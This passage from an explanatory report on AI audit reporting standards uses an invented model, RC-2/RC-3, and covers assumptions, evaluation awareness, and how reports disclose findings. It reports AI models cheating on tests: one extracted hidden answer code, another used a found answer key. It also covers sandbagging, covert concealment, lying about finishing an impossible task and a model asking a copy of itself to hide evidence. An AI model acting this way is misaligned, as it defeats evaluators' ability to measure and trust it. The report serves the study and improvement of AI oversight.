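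- An assumption is something the auditors relied on without verifying it. RC-2's developer told them it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and they read the model's written reasoning on that basis.
- An exclusion is something the audit deliberately did not examine. RC-2's auditors did not test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
- A limitation is a weakness in the evidence about something the audit did examine. RC-2's agent runs stopped after 200 steps, so a fault that takes longer to develop could not appear.
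- A validity condition must keep holding for a conclusion to stand. The rate in F2 applies only while RC-2's command line has no internet access.

The same fact can belong under two headings. If nobody checked that RC-2 was offline during the tests, that is an assumption, and it may have been false all along. The requirement that RC-2 stay offline after release is a validity condition, which may be true on the day of the report and false a month later. The auditors could settle the assumption in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, but they cannot check in advance whether RC-2 will stay offline.

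Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give the reason for any exclusion, such as a lack of resources or the developer's refusal of access. A biological test that the developer refused to allow is more worrying than one the auditors skipped because a specialist firm was already doing it.

### Assumptions on the record

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how an evaluator can state its assumptions. METR concluded that, over the next six months, OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep themselves running beyond human control. It published a table of the five assumptions behind this conclusion, with OpenAI's assurances beside them. Two of the assumptions were that OpenAI had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide relevant information, and that the model had no unexpectedly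 easy opportunities to sabotage safety work inside the company. METR stated that it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true.

The fifth assumption concerned METR's forecast of how fast capabilities could grow. For this assumption, readers learn only that OpenAI shared confidential information, so they cannot assess the support for it.

METR also listed what it had left out, including the model's alignment, its usefulness for biological weapons and its persuasive abilities. It excluded most kinds of sabotage by the model inside OpenAI because a convincing assessment might have required working much more closely with the company.

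OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card briefly states the assumption that the model's safety results mostly also hold for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting in which the same model does more work in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it judged that the setting could matter, so readers have to rely on that judgement for everything else.

Auditors can replace some assumptions with evidence, but this takes time and money. At the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them, and an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they gather most of their evidence themselves over several months, for perhaps $1 million or more. Both costs are loose estimates. Even at this level, auditors assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

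### "Declare and Justify"

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. The paper objects to developers' common inference that a model is safe to release because it failed at tasks evaluators chose to stand in for a dangerous activity. This inference works only if the evaluators considered the right threats, chose good stand-ins and got the model to do its best.

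The evaluators need to have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse, because evaluators only have to anticipate what human attackers could think of, although that is hard when the attacker is a government. A model acting on its own might notice a route to harm that no human has considered. For ordinary harms, evaluators who miss an obscure threat may still have covered most of the risk. This argument is weaker for catastrophic harms, because a single missed route could be enough to cause one.

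The stand-in tasks, or proxies, must also be good ones. Barnett and Thiergart set the strict standard that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model fails to break into a practice network that has no employees, evaluators cannot conclude that it would fail to break into a real company's network, because it might do so by tricking an employee.

The best evidence against such a strict standard is METR's finding that AI agents generally do better on programming benchmarks than in messier real settings. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what a model can do in practice. This suggests that a model that fails the proxy will usually fail the real task too, though this isn't guaranteed. But the evidence comes from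 past models, and Barnett and Thiergart worry about a model that succeeds in a way nobody expected.

Finally, the evaluators need to have drawn out the model's full abilities. For misuse, they can try to get more out of the model than attackers would by using better access, such as a version without safety training. For harm that a model might cause on its own, they have to get close to the true limit of what it can do. They might not know the best method, or the model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone can currently justify this assumption. This objection is probably the strongest part of their argument, since measured performance often keeps rising as evaluators allow more computation.

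Predicting the dangers of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act. METR's six-month forecast depended on past trends continuing, and METR acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should require a published list of assumptions, with a justification for each, and have outside experts review it. A developer that provides no list, or inadequate justifications, should have to stop development. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

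The halt is much harder to defend than the list. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that nobody can yet justify assuming full elicitation for autonomous systems, so the rule would stop work on every high-risk system, whatever the evaluations found. They could reply that nobody should build such systems without being able to tell how dangerous they are. That is a serious argument for a general pause, but a regulator unwilling to impose one would be tempted to accept weak justifications instead. Regulators could still require the list alone. METR's table has only five rows, and readers learn a great deal from it.

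The argument also applies mainly when auditors report that they found nothing, because that is when they need the assumptions. F1 would still be a real fault even if the auditors had missed every other threat to RC-2, because they made the bypass work 12 times.

### Assumptions about the test

Auditors can list only the assumptions they notice, and some that they miss concern the test itself. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed the benchmark from its oddly specific questions, found the answer key and used it. The test works only if the model does not find the answer key while searching the web. Partly for this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators use private or newly written tasks where possible.

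Scoring also depends on assumptions. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

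METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group looks for such cases. METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide which ones to rescore. METR normally counts cheating as failure. The table shows how much this rule has affected the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | If it counts as success |
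|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11 hours | More than 270 hours |

For the oldest model, the choice changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, so METR could reasonably say it did not change its conclusion. The factor was about two for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An assumption that hardly mattered in 2025 now determines the result, although the 270-hour estimate is not a real measurement, because METR does not trust any estimate above 16 hours.

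Neither rule is exactly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't do the task without cheating, when it may have cheated because that was easier, and counting it as success credits the model with an ability it never showed. METR also tried discarding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. This removed all the model's data on several of the most informative long tasks and produced an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

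METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The uncertainty about cheating therefore led METR to rely more on evidence it had not produced itself.

RC-2's auditors similarly assumed that the agent could not fool their software. The software checked all 300 agent runs for actions outside the task, but people read only 60 of the records. If the agent could fool the software, for example by restoring a file just before the check, the true count in F2 could be higher than three.

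### When a model recognises the test

The assumption that a model behaves in tests as it will after release is especially hard to check. A test by Apollo Research in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card illustrates this. To see whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, Apollo let it learn that if it scored too well, its developers might remove the ability in question or decide not to release it. In the main test, it had an incentive to score below 50 percent.

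GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly despite the incentive. But in 52 percent of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, and it sometimes named the type of test. The figure was zero in comparison samples without the incentive, so the incentive meant to tempt the model seems to have made it suspect a test.

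The good result could mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or only that it does not sandbag when it thinks someone is checking. The figures help a little in deciding between these explanations. If each sample was one question, the model got about 99.2 percent of the samples without clear signs of suspicion right, even if every wrong answer came from that 48 percent of the total. The suspicions it wrote down therefore cannot explain much of its good behaviour.

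A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. Anthropic found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model put into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe other work by Anthropic in which the signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems from a programming benchmark but in under 1 percent of real conversations. This shows that a model can internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

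Apollo Research has more direct evidence of a change in behaviour. Working with OpenAI, it edited the o3 model's written reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as concealing something its users would want to know. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

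Apollo concludes that evaluators with black-box access must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects the results. It recommends giving outside evaluators access to models' internal activity, which would also benefit Apollo's own work. The assumption is a sensible precaution in tests of deception, but experiments on a few models are not enough to show that it is always true. Awareness also does not always make models look good. GPT-5.5 showed more awareness overall than GPT-5.4, yet it lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

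Evaluators also need an assumption to interpret bad behaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning assumes that careful misbehaviour leaves similar traces to careless misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported give some reason to doubt that, because they included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

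### Narrowing the claim

If auditors cannot rule out a difference between tested and released behaviour, they can still claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

*differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like ordinary use*

In an invented example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that the rate after release will be below 10 percent. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 and the rate after release is 25 percent, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

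An overall average cannot reveal such a difference. Imagine one model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use, and another that behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of tests and ordinary tasks, both models score 50 percent. Auditors therefore have to measure and report the two conditions separately. The paper proposes a procedure for this, called TRACE:

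1. The auditors quote the original claim and state exactly what they will measure, how they will score it and what threshold applies.
2. They prepare test-like and ordinary versions of the tasks. People who do not know which version they are reading try to tell them apart, and the auditors list the features that give the tests away.
3. They look for other signs that the model recognises tests, in its written reasoning and, if they have access, in its internal activity.
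4. They run the same version of the model on both sets, score both by the same rule and calculate the differential. They then remove the suspected clues one at a time to see which ones affect the result.
5. They publish the original claim next to the narrower one that the evidence supports.

Some claims hold up better than others if RC-2 behaves differently outside the audit. "This bypass can defeat RC-2's safeguards" remains true because the auditors saw it happen. "RC-2 leaves its task in about 1 percent of runs" becomes weaker if the differential is large or unknown, and "RC-2 leaves its task in fewer than 3 percent of runs" could turn out to be false. If the auditors cannot build a convincing ordinary version of the task, they should mark the claim as undetermined.

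Suppose RC-2's auditors rewrote their 30 agent tasks to look like customers' requests, did another 300 runs, and saw RC-2 leave its task in nine of them instead of three. The differential would be −2 percentage points (1 percent minus 3 percent). They could replace "RC-2 leaves its task in about 1 percent of runs" with "RC-2 left its task in 3 of 300 runs on our test tasks and in 9 of 300 on tasks written to resemble customers' requests".

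The results did not yet show that RC-2 behaves worse with customers. If its true rate were the same in both conditions, 12 departures would split at least this unevenly about one time in seven. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent would require about 770 runs in each condition. The method therefore needs many runs to measure rare behaviour, which is often what auditors care about most.

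More money would not solve every problem with the method. Someone has to decide what ordinary use looks like, and a developer that decided alone could choose conditions that favour its model. A model might also recognise the rewritten tasks as tests, even if people could not. Its behaviour would then be similar in both conditions, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that their original claim was sound. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that models may detect features that people miss. They have so far applied the method only to published accounts of earlier incidents, not in a new audit.

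### Letting conclusions lapse

Even a narrow claim can go out of date. METR's low-risk conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only the next six months and assumed no sudden break in the trend. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to carry conditions like these and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would specify the model version, its safeguards and how the developer offers it to users, and state which kinds of change require a new review. The developer would have to tell them about such changes in advance. Aviation regulators similarly require an organisation to apply to amend its certificate if it changes enough to stop meeting the requirements.

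RC-2's auditors could write three conditions:

1. Input filter 5.2 and output filter 5.1 stay in place, with the thresholds in the manifest. If either filter changes, the success rate in F1 lapses until the auditors have repeated the 30 attempts.
2. The agent has only the tools in the manifest, has no internet access and stops after 200 steps. If the developer adds a tool or relaxes a limit, the rate in F2 lapses.
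3. Every week, the developer checks a random sample of 1,000 customer tasks. If RC-2 acted outside its task in 40 or more of them, the rate in F2 lapses, even if nothing in the manifest has changed.

Both rates also depend on the weights, so they stopped describing the product when the developer retrained RC-2 to make RC-3.

The third condition's threshold of 40 comes from the audit's uncertainty. The auditors' results were compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9 percent, or 29 departures in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, chance alone would produce 40 or more in only about 3 percent of weeks, so such a count would be good evidence that the audit had underestimated the problem. The condition also covers changes in how people use the model. OpenAI warns that its own tests on realistic conversations reflect one point in time, because users' requests change. The check uses real tasks, so the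 auditors do not have to guess what ordinary use looks like. But it depends on complete logs, so the developer would have to repair F3 first.

A lapsed conclusion may still be true. If the developer gives RC-2 internet access, RC-2 may still leave its task in about 1 percent of runs, but nobody has measured the rate with that access, so the developer should stop quoting the old figure. F1 would not lapse, because it records something that happened to a particular version on a particular day.

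The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, and sometimes the only one. An automatic rule therefore works only if the developer reports changes honestly or the auditors can monitor the service themselves. The conditions must also be strict enough to catch important changes, but not so strict that the conclusions lapse every week. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. RC-2's auditors could avoid that question by tying their conclusions to every line of the manifest, but then correcting a typo in the system prompt would void F1's and F2's rates.

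## What the proposed reporting standards require

The auditors of the invented RC-3 now have a manifest, figures for their search, rated findings and a list of conditions. No current standard requires them to put all of these into one report. Since 2025, researchers, government institutes and OpenAI have each proposed what a report on AI testing should contain. The proposals cover different kinds of test, and most are voluntary for developers.

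### Law, formal standards, guidance and research

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act, which is law, by following the EU's code of practice. They may show this another way, but Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect most to follow the code because it is unclear what else regulators would accept (*Audit Cards*).

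Staufer and colleagues analysed the code's third draft, from March 2025. Under that draft, developers, not auditors, would send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report, which would not go to the public, would cover the scope, methods and resources of the model's evaluations and the expertise of the evaluators. Developers would also have to check outside evaluators for conflicts of interest, but would not have to disclose those conflicts in the report.

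A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body adopts, usually after long committee work. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has outlined a first draft of a standard for testing AI, intended for the international bodies ISO and IEC. NIST does not expect the standard to prescribe particular test methods, because they are changing so fast. Auditors could probably follow such a standard fully and still have to decide for themselves what to write about F1.

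The documents described here are guidance, so nobody has to follow them. NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial draft for voluntary use and took comments until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST's draft, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as support for outside evaluators. Canada's institute published its own broader principles, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the country's industry department. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is also guidance, though it comes from a company whose models the evaluators test.

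The other three are audit cards, the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, and the report structure and assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. These are research proposals and are not binding.

### Audit cards and STREAM

Staufer and colleagues propose the broadest template for audit reports. They read 25 earlier works on AI testing, interviewed ten people in the field and settled on six subjects: who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the report.

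A checklist breaks the reporting requirements into specific questions: which version the auditors tested, which parts of the system they excluded, how many people took part and for how long, and what changes would make the audit obsolete. The answers can go into an existing system card instead of a separate document.

STREAM is much narrower. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors designed it in 2025 for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three of them, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later applied it to published reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The first version has 28 criteria. Evaluators should name the exact model version, state which safeguards were active, give an example question, and compare the model with human experts where they can. They should also state what evidence would have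 changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them.

STREAM also calls for evaluators to explain any departure from a benchmark's usual method. For example, OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models a version of a virology test with one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI could hardly have mentioned the difference in method, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the report was released. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide an improvement.

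### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters they can switch off; some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
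| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's internals, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

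In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second to become achievable by mid-2026 and thought the others might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The assurance level indicates how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the system is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level also doesn't indicate how serious an individual finding is, so auditors could find a critical fault in an AAL-1 audit.

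RC-2's audit would be at the bottom of this scale, if it qualified at all. It lasted ten working days, which is about right for a short AAL-1 audit, but the auditors saw only the model's answers and written reasoning. AAL-1 auditors typically also get log probabilities and can interview key staff.

Besides the level, Brundage and colleagues want a report to include the audit's scope and any exclusions, its conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind the conclusions, recommendations for correcting faults, and detailed documentation where confidentiality allows. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions. They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

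### Guidance from OpenAI and governments

OpenAI says evaluators should choose a harness that fits the claim their test is meant to support. To estimate the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user might build. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should match the harness to the kind of attacker they are concerned about. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its testers used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that carried their bypass from one message to the next. Testing only single prompts would have supported a narrower claim about resistance to simple attacks.

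OpenAI's list of what to report has six items:

1. The claim that the test supports.
2. The content of the test, in enough detail to show which skills or failures it covers.
3. The tested system: model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
4. The budget, such as tokens, attempts, time and cost.
5. The methods of elicitation, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim.
6. The checks for problems that could distort the result.

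The last item covers cases where the model cheats, refuses, sandbags, is aware that it is being tested, or has already seen the answers. OpenAI also warns about broken tasks, such as one that nobody could complete because a file is missing. Evaluators should report what they found and how it changed the score.

However, OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or for a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. F2 is that kind of finding, since nobody asked RC-2 to leave its task. Many of the six items still make sense for F2, but an auditor who applied them to it would be going beyond their stated purpose.

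The international network's guidance covers even less of what RC-2's auditors did. It deals with running existing benchmarks that software scores automatically, and excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. F1 and F2 fall outside that scope, as does F3, a fault in the serving software that no benchmark would reveal. Members of the network plan to work on agents next.

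Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings, whether safeguards were on, and the commit hash that identifies their test code. To avoid tuning a prompt to suit the test, they should divide the questions into separate groups, with two to five questions for exploration, around 70 to 80 percent for improving the setup, and the rest for the reported score. The network calls failure to separate these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

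The Canadian principles apply to any kind of test. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to explain the purpose of the test, its method, the version and settings of the model, the limits on interpreting the result, and any conflict of interest. It also wants nearly every evaluation to include confidence intervals, because a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83.

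### What they have in common

The table compares the six proposals on the fields that RC-2's auditors needed. "Yes" means the proposal explicitly calls for the information, and "partly" means it calls for something close to it. The entries for STREAM follow its summary checklist. NIST's draft has no separate row because the network built its guidance on it.

| Proposal | Exact version | Search effort | Severity rating | Re-review | Assumptions | Exclusions |
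|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| STREAM | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| The network | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| ISED | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

The six proposed standards cover severity and re-review least. None calls for a severity rating for each finding or lists the result of a second check as something to report. Another reader might change some of the "partly" entries, but could not easily fill the severity and re-review columns.

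OpenAI comes closest to requiring reports to cover severity. It notes that knowing the cost of a successful attack makes severity easier to judge, but its list includes only the cost. Brundage and colleagues come closest to requiring re-review, because they want auditors to recommend corrections and to look again after major changes. They also expect companies to correct some faults before the results are published, so it is surprising that their report has no place to record whether the corrections worked.

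Most of the proposed standards were probably written with evaluations in mind. A score of 59 percent on a virology test contains no fault to rate or correct. An audit like RC-2's produces findings as well as scores, so its auditors also have to borrow reporting practices from software security reviews.

Nearly all the proposals call for the exact model version, but an evaluator could satisfy most of them with a label such as "RC-3". None calls for the report to include a digest of the model's weights. The commit hash that the network asks for identifies the test code, not the model. At the higher assurance levels in Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

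The two proposals marked "yes" for search effort require different figures. Staufer and colleagues ask for the number of people, the time and the computing resources used, while OpenAI asks for tokens, attempts and cost per success. RC-2's auditors needed both sets of figures.

### How published reports measure up

Staufer and colleagues applied their template to 20 reports on AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine subjects, giving 0 if the report did not cover the subject, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it comprehensively. The average score was 0.86.

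| Subject | Average score, out of 2 | Reports that covered it at all, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 18 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 20 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 12 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 |
| How the developer chose and paid evaluators, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 3 |

Twelve reports mentioned assumptions, but none covered them comprehensively. No report stated what would make its results obsolete, so none had anything like RC-2's validity conditions.

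Outside evaluators did only slightly better than developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes average 0.97 on the published scores, compared with 0.80 for the developers' 13. All seven scored zero on selection, payment and conflicts of interest, the details a reader most needs to judge an outsider's independence. The three developer reports that scored above zero there mostly described people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model.

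These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was. A team that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a three-point scale loses detail. Their template also has no field for severity or re-review, so the survey doesn't show how often reports include either.

An evaluation developer at an AI company told Staufer and colleagues that reports often omit information about the evaluators because time is short, or because the writers think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

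Reed and colleagues looked at fewer reports in more depth. They used STREAM to rate the biological and chemical benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two analysts rated each criterion separately, and all three authors then resolved any differences. They also sent the ratings to the companies and considered any objections. These steps were useful because they had helped write STREAM, but the ratings still reflected their own view of what matters.

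By the paper's count, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual reports met fewer. For their best-described benchmarks, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. All three could therefore improve by copying one another. For instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

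Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

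All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the reports gave an example question from a benchmark, fully described how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion about risk.

Both counts are now old, since neither includes a report from after June 2025, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. METR's table of five assumptions, published in November 2025, is better than anything Staufer and colleagues found on assumptions in their 20 reports. But METR published the table voluntarily, and one good example is weak evidence of what most evaluators do.

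### A one-page report for RC-3

People who make decisions about AI may not read a long report. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because policymakers have little time and read them only at a high level. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard public summary, with the auditor confirming that it fairly represents the full report. For RC-3, one page might look like this:

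| Field | Entry for RC-3 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Are F1 to F3 corrected, and can a short search find other faults? |
| Version | RC-3, weights digest 7d1c…a93e; full manifest attached |
| Assurance | Limited. Outside our own tests, we relied on the developer's statements |
| Auditors | Four people, paid a fixed fee by the developer; none owns shares in it |
| Access | The model's answers and written reasoning |
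| Effort | RC-2: ten working days, 260 hours. RC-3: two working days, including 12 hours spent on variations of F1 |
| F1, safeguard bypass | Severity: High (developer: Medium). Worked in 12 of 30 attempts on RC-2 and 0 of 30 on RC-3. Corrected for the reported bypass; the true rate could be as high as 9.5% |
| F2, acting outside the task | Severity: Medium. 3 of 300 runs on RC-2, 0 of 30 on RC-3. Could not be verified; the developer accepts the uncertainty |
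| F3, missing logs | Severity: Low. Corrected; we read the new code and checked the logs |
| F4, harmless requests blocked | New on RC-3. Severity: Low. 14 of 200 blocked, up from 4 of 200 on RC-2 |
| Assumed, not checked | The service we tested was running RC-3. The developer did not train the model to hide its reasoning |
| Not examined | Help with biological weapons, which a specialist firm is testing |
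| Limits of the tests | Agent runs stopped after 200 steps or 10 million tokens |
| Conclusions lapse if | The weights, filters, tools or run limits in the manifest change |
| Withheld | The prompts used in F1; the developer has them |

Most of these fields come from the six proposals. The digest, severity ratings and repair statuses come from software practice.

Someone deciding whether to use RC-3 could see from this page that the auditors spent most of their time on an earlier version and that F2 may still be there. The phrase "independently audited before release" would leave out both facts. If the customers' manifest later lists a new tool, they can see that the auditors' conclusions no longer apply.

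The page omits the details needed to repeat the audit, which belong in the full report. It also omits the narrower claim that the TRACE procedure would produce, because the auditors had no time to build ordinary versions of their tasks for RC-3.

### Box-ticking, attackers and ageing forms

Critics of templates worry that people will fill in the form instead of doing the work. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people pursue the measure rather than what it was supposed to measure. ISED similarly warns that rigid reporting could encourage developers to game the tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the paperwork could be a heavy burden for a small team already short of time. Time spent on forms for RC-3, for example, leaves less time to try to get around its filter.

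Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should fix the goals of an audit but leave the methods flexible, so that auditors can choose their own tests and widen the scope if they notice something unexpected. They also say an independent body should inspect audits, for example by having a second team with the same access repeat one. No such body exists yet, and repeating an audit would roughly double its cost, so inspectors could probably check only a few.

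The choice of questions can make an audit report more informative. Staufer and colleagues' checklist includes a question about whether the time available was sufficient for comprehensive testing, which is easy to answer with just "yes". It also covers how many auditors took part and how much time they committed. The question about time committed is harder to answer vaguely, because a reader who sees "two days" can judge whether that was enough.

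A second worry is that a detailed report could help attackers, as publishing the prompts behind F1 would. Publishing test questions can also make a benchmark unreliable, since developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not.

ISED proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The developer gets the full description of a vulnerability so that it can fix the problem. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, may get sensitive material under controls. The public gets enough to understand the result, such as how the evaluators built a dataset, but not the dangerous contents. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can show what it withholds to an independent party, which can then publicly confirm that the work followed good practice. They also think that publishing a single example question, with details such as the name of a pathogen removed, would carry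 little risk.

Publishing a summary works well for corrected faults and for benchmarks, but less well for a serious fault that remains in a released model, because attackers can learn where to look even from a summary. Knowing that somebody found a working bypass in 90 hours might alone persuade another team to spend 90 hours looking for one. Auditors could reasonably delay publishing such a finding while the developer works on it, as long as the report eventually includes it. But a developer might call a finding dangerous because it is embarrassing, so somebody else needs to see what the public version leaves out.

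Forms also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. The network's guidance leaves out agents, even though companies already sell them. A form designed in 2025 might not have included a question about how evaluators scored cheating, but the scoring method later determined METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

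A standard can sensibly separate the requirements that will last from those that will go out of date. However capable models become, readers will need to know the version tested, the effort spent, the assumptions made and what was excluded. The list of things that might distort a test will need frequent revision. STREAM has a version number and describes its first version as initial, so a report can state which edition it follows.

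Revising the standards makes reports harder to compare, because two editions may require different figures. When METR expanded its set of tasks and switched to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. Auditors who had RC-3 for two days would probably be unable to retest it after a revision.

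## Who pays for, sees and publishes the report

The one-page report for the invented RC-3 mentions that the developer paid the auditors a fixed fee and that none of them owns shares in it. A reader could wrongly conclude that the auditors were free to write whatever they liked. Independence involves at least four conditions, and an auditor can meet one without meeting the others:

- Money: the auditor's income does not depend on what it finds.
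- Method: the auditor decides what to test and how.
- Access: the auditor can see what it needs to see, even if the developer would rather not show it.
- Publication: the auditor can publish its conclusions, including unwelcome ones.

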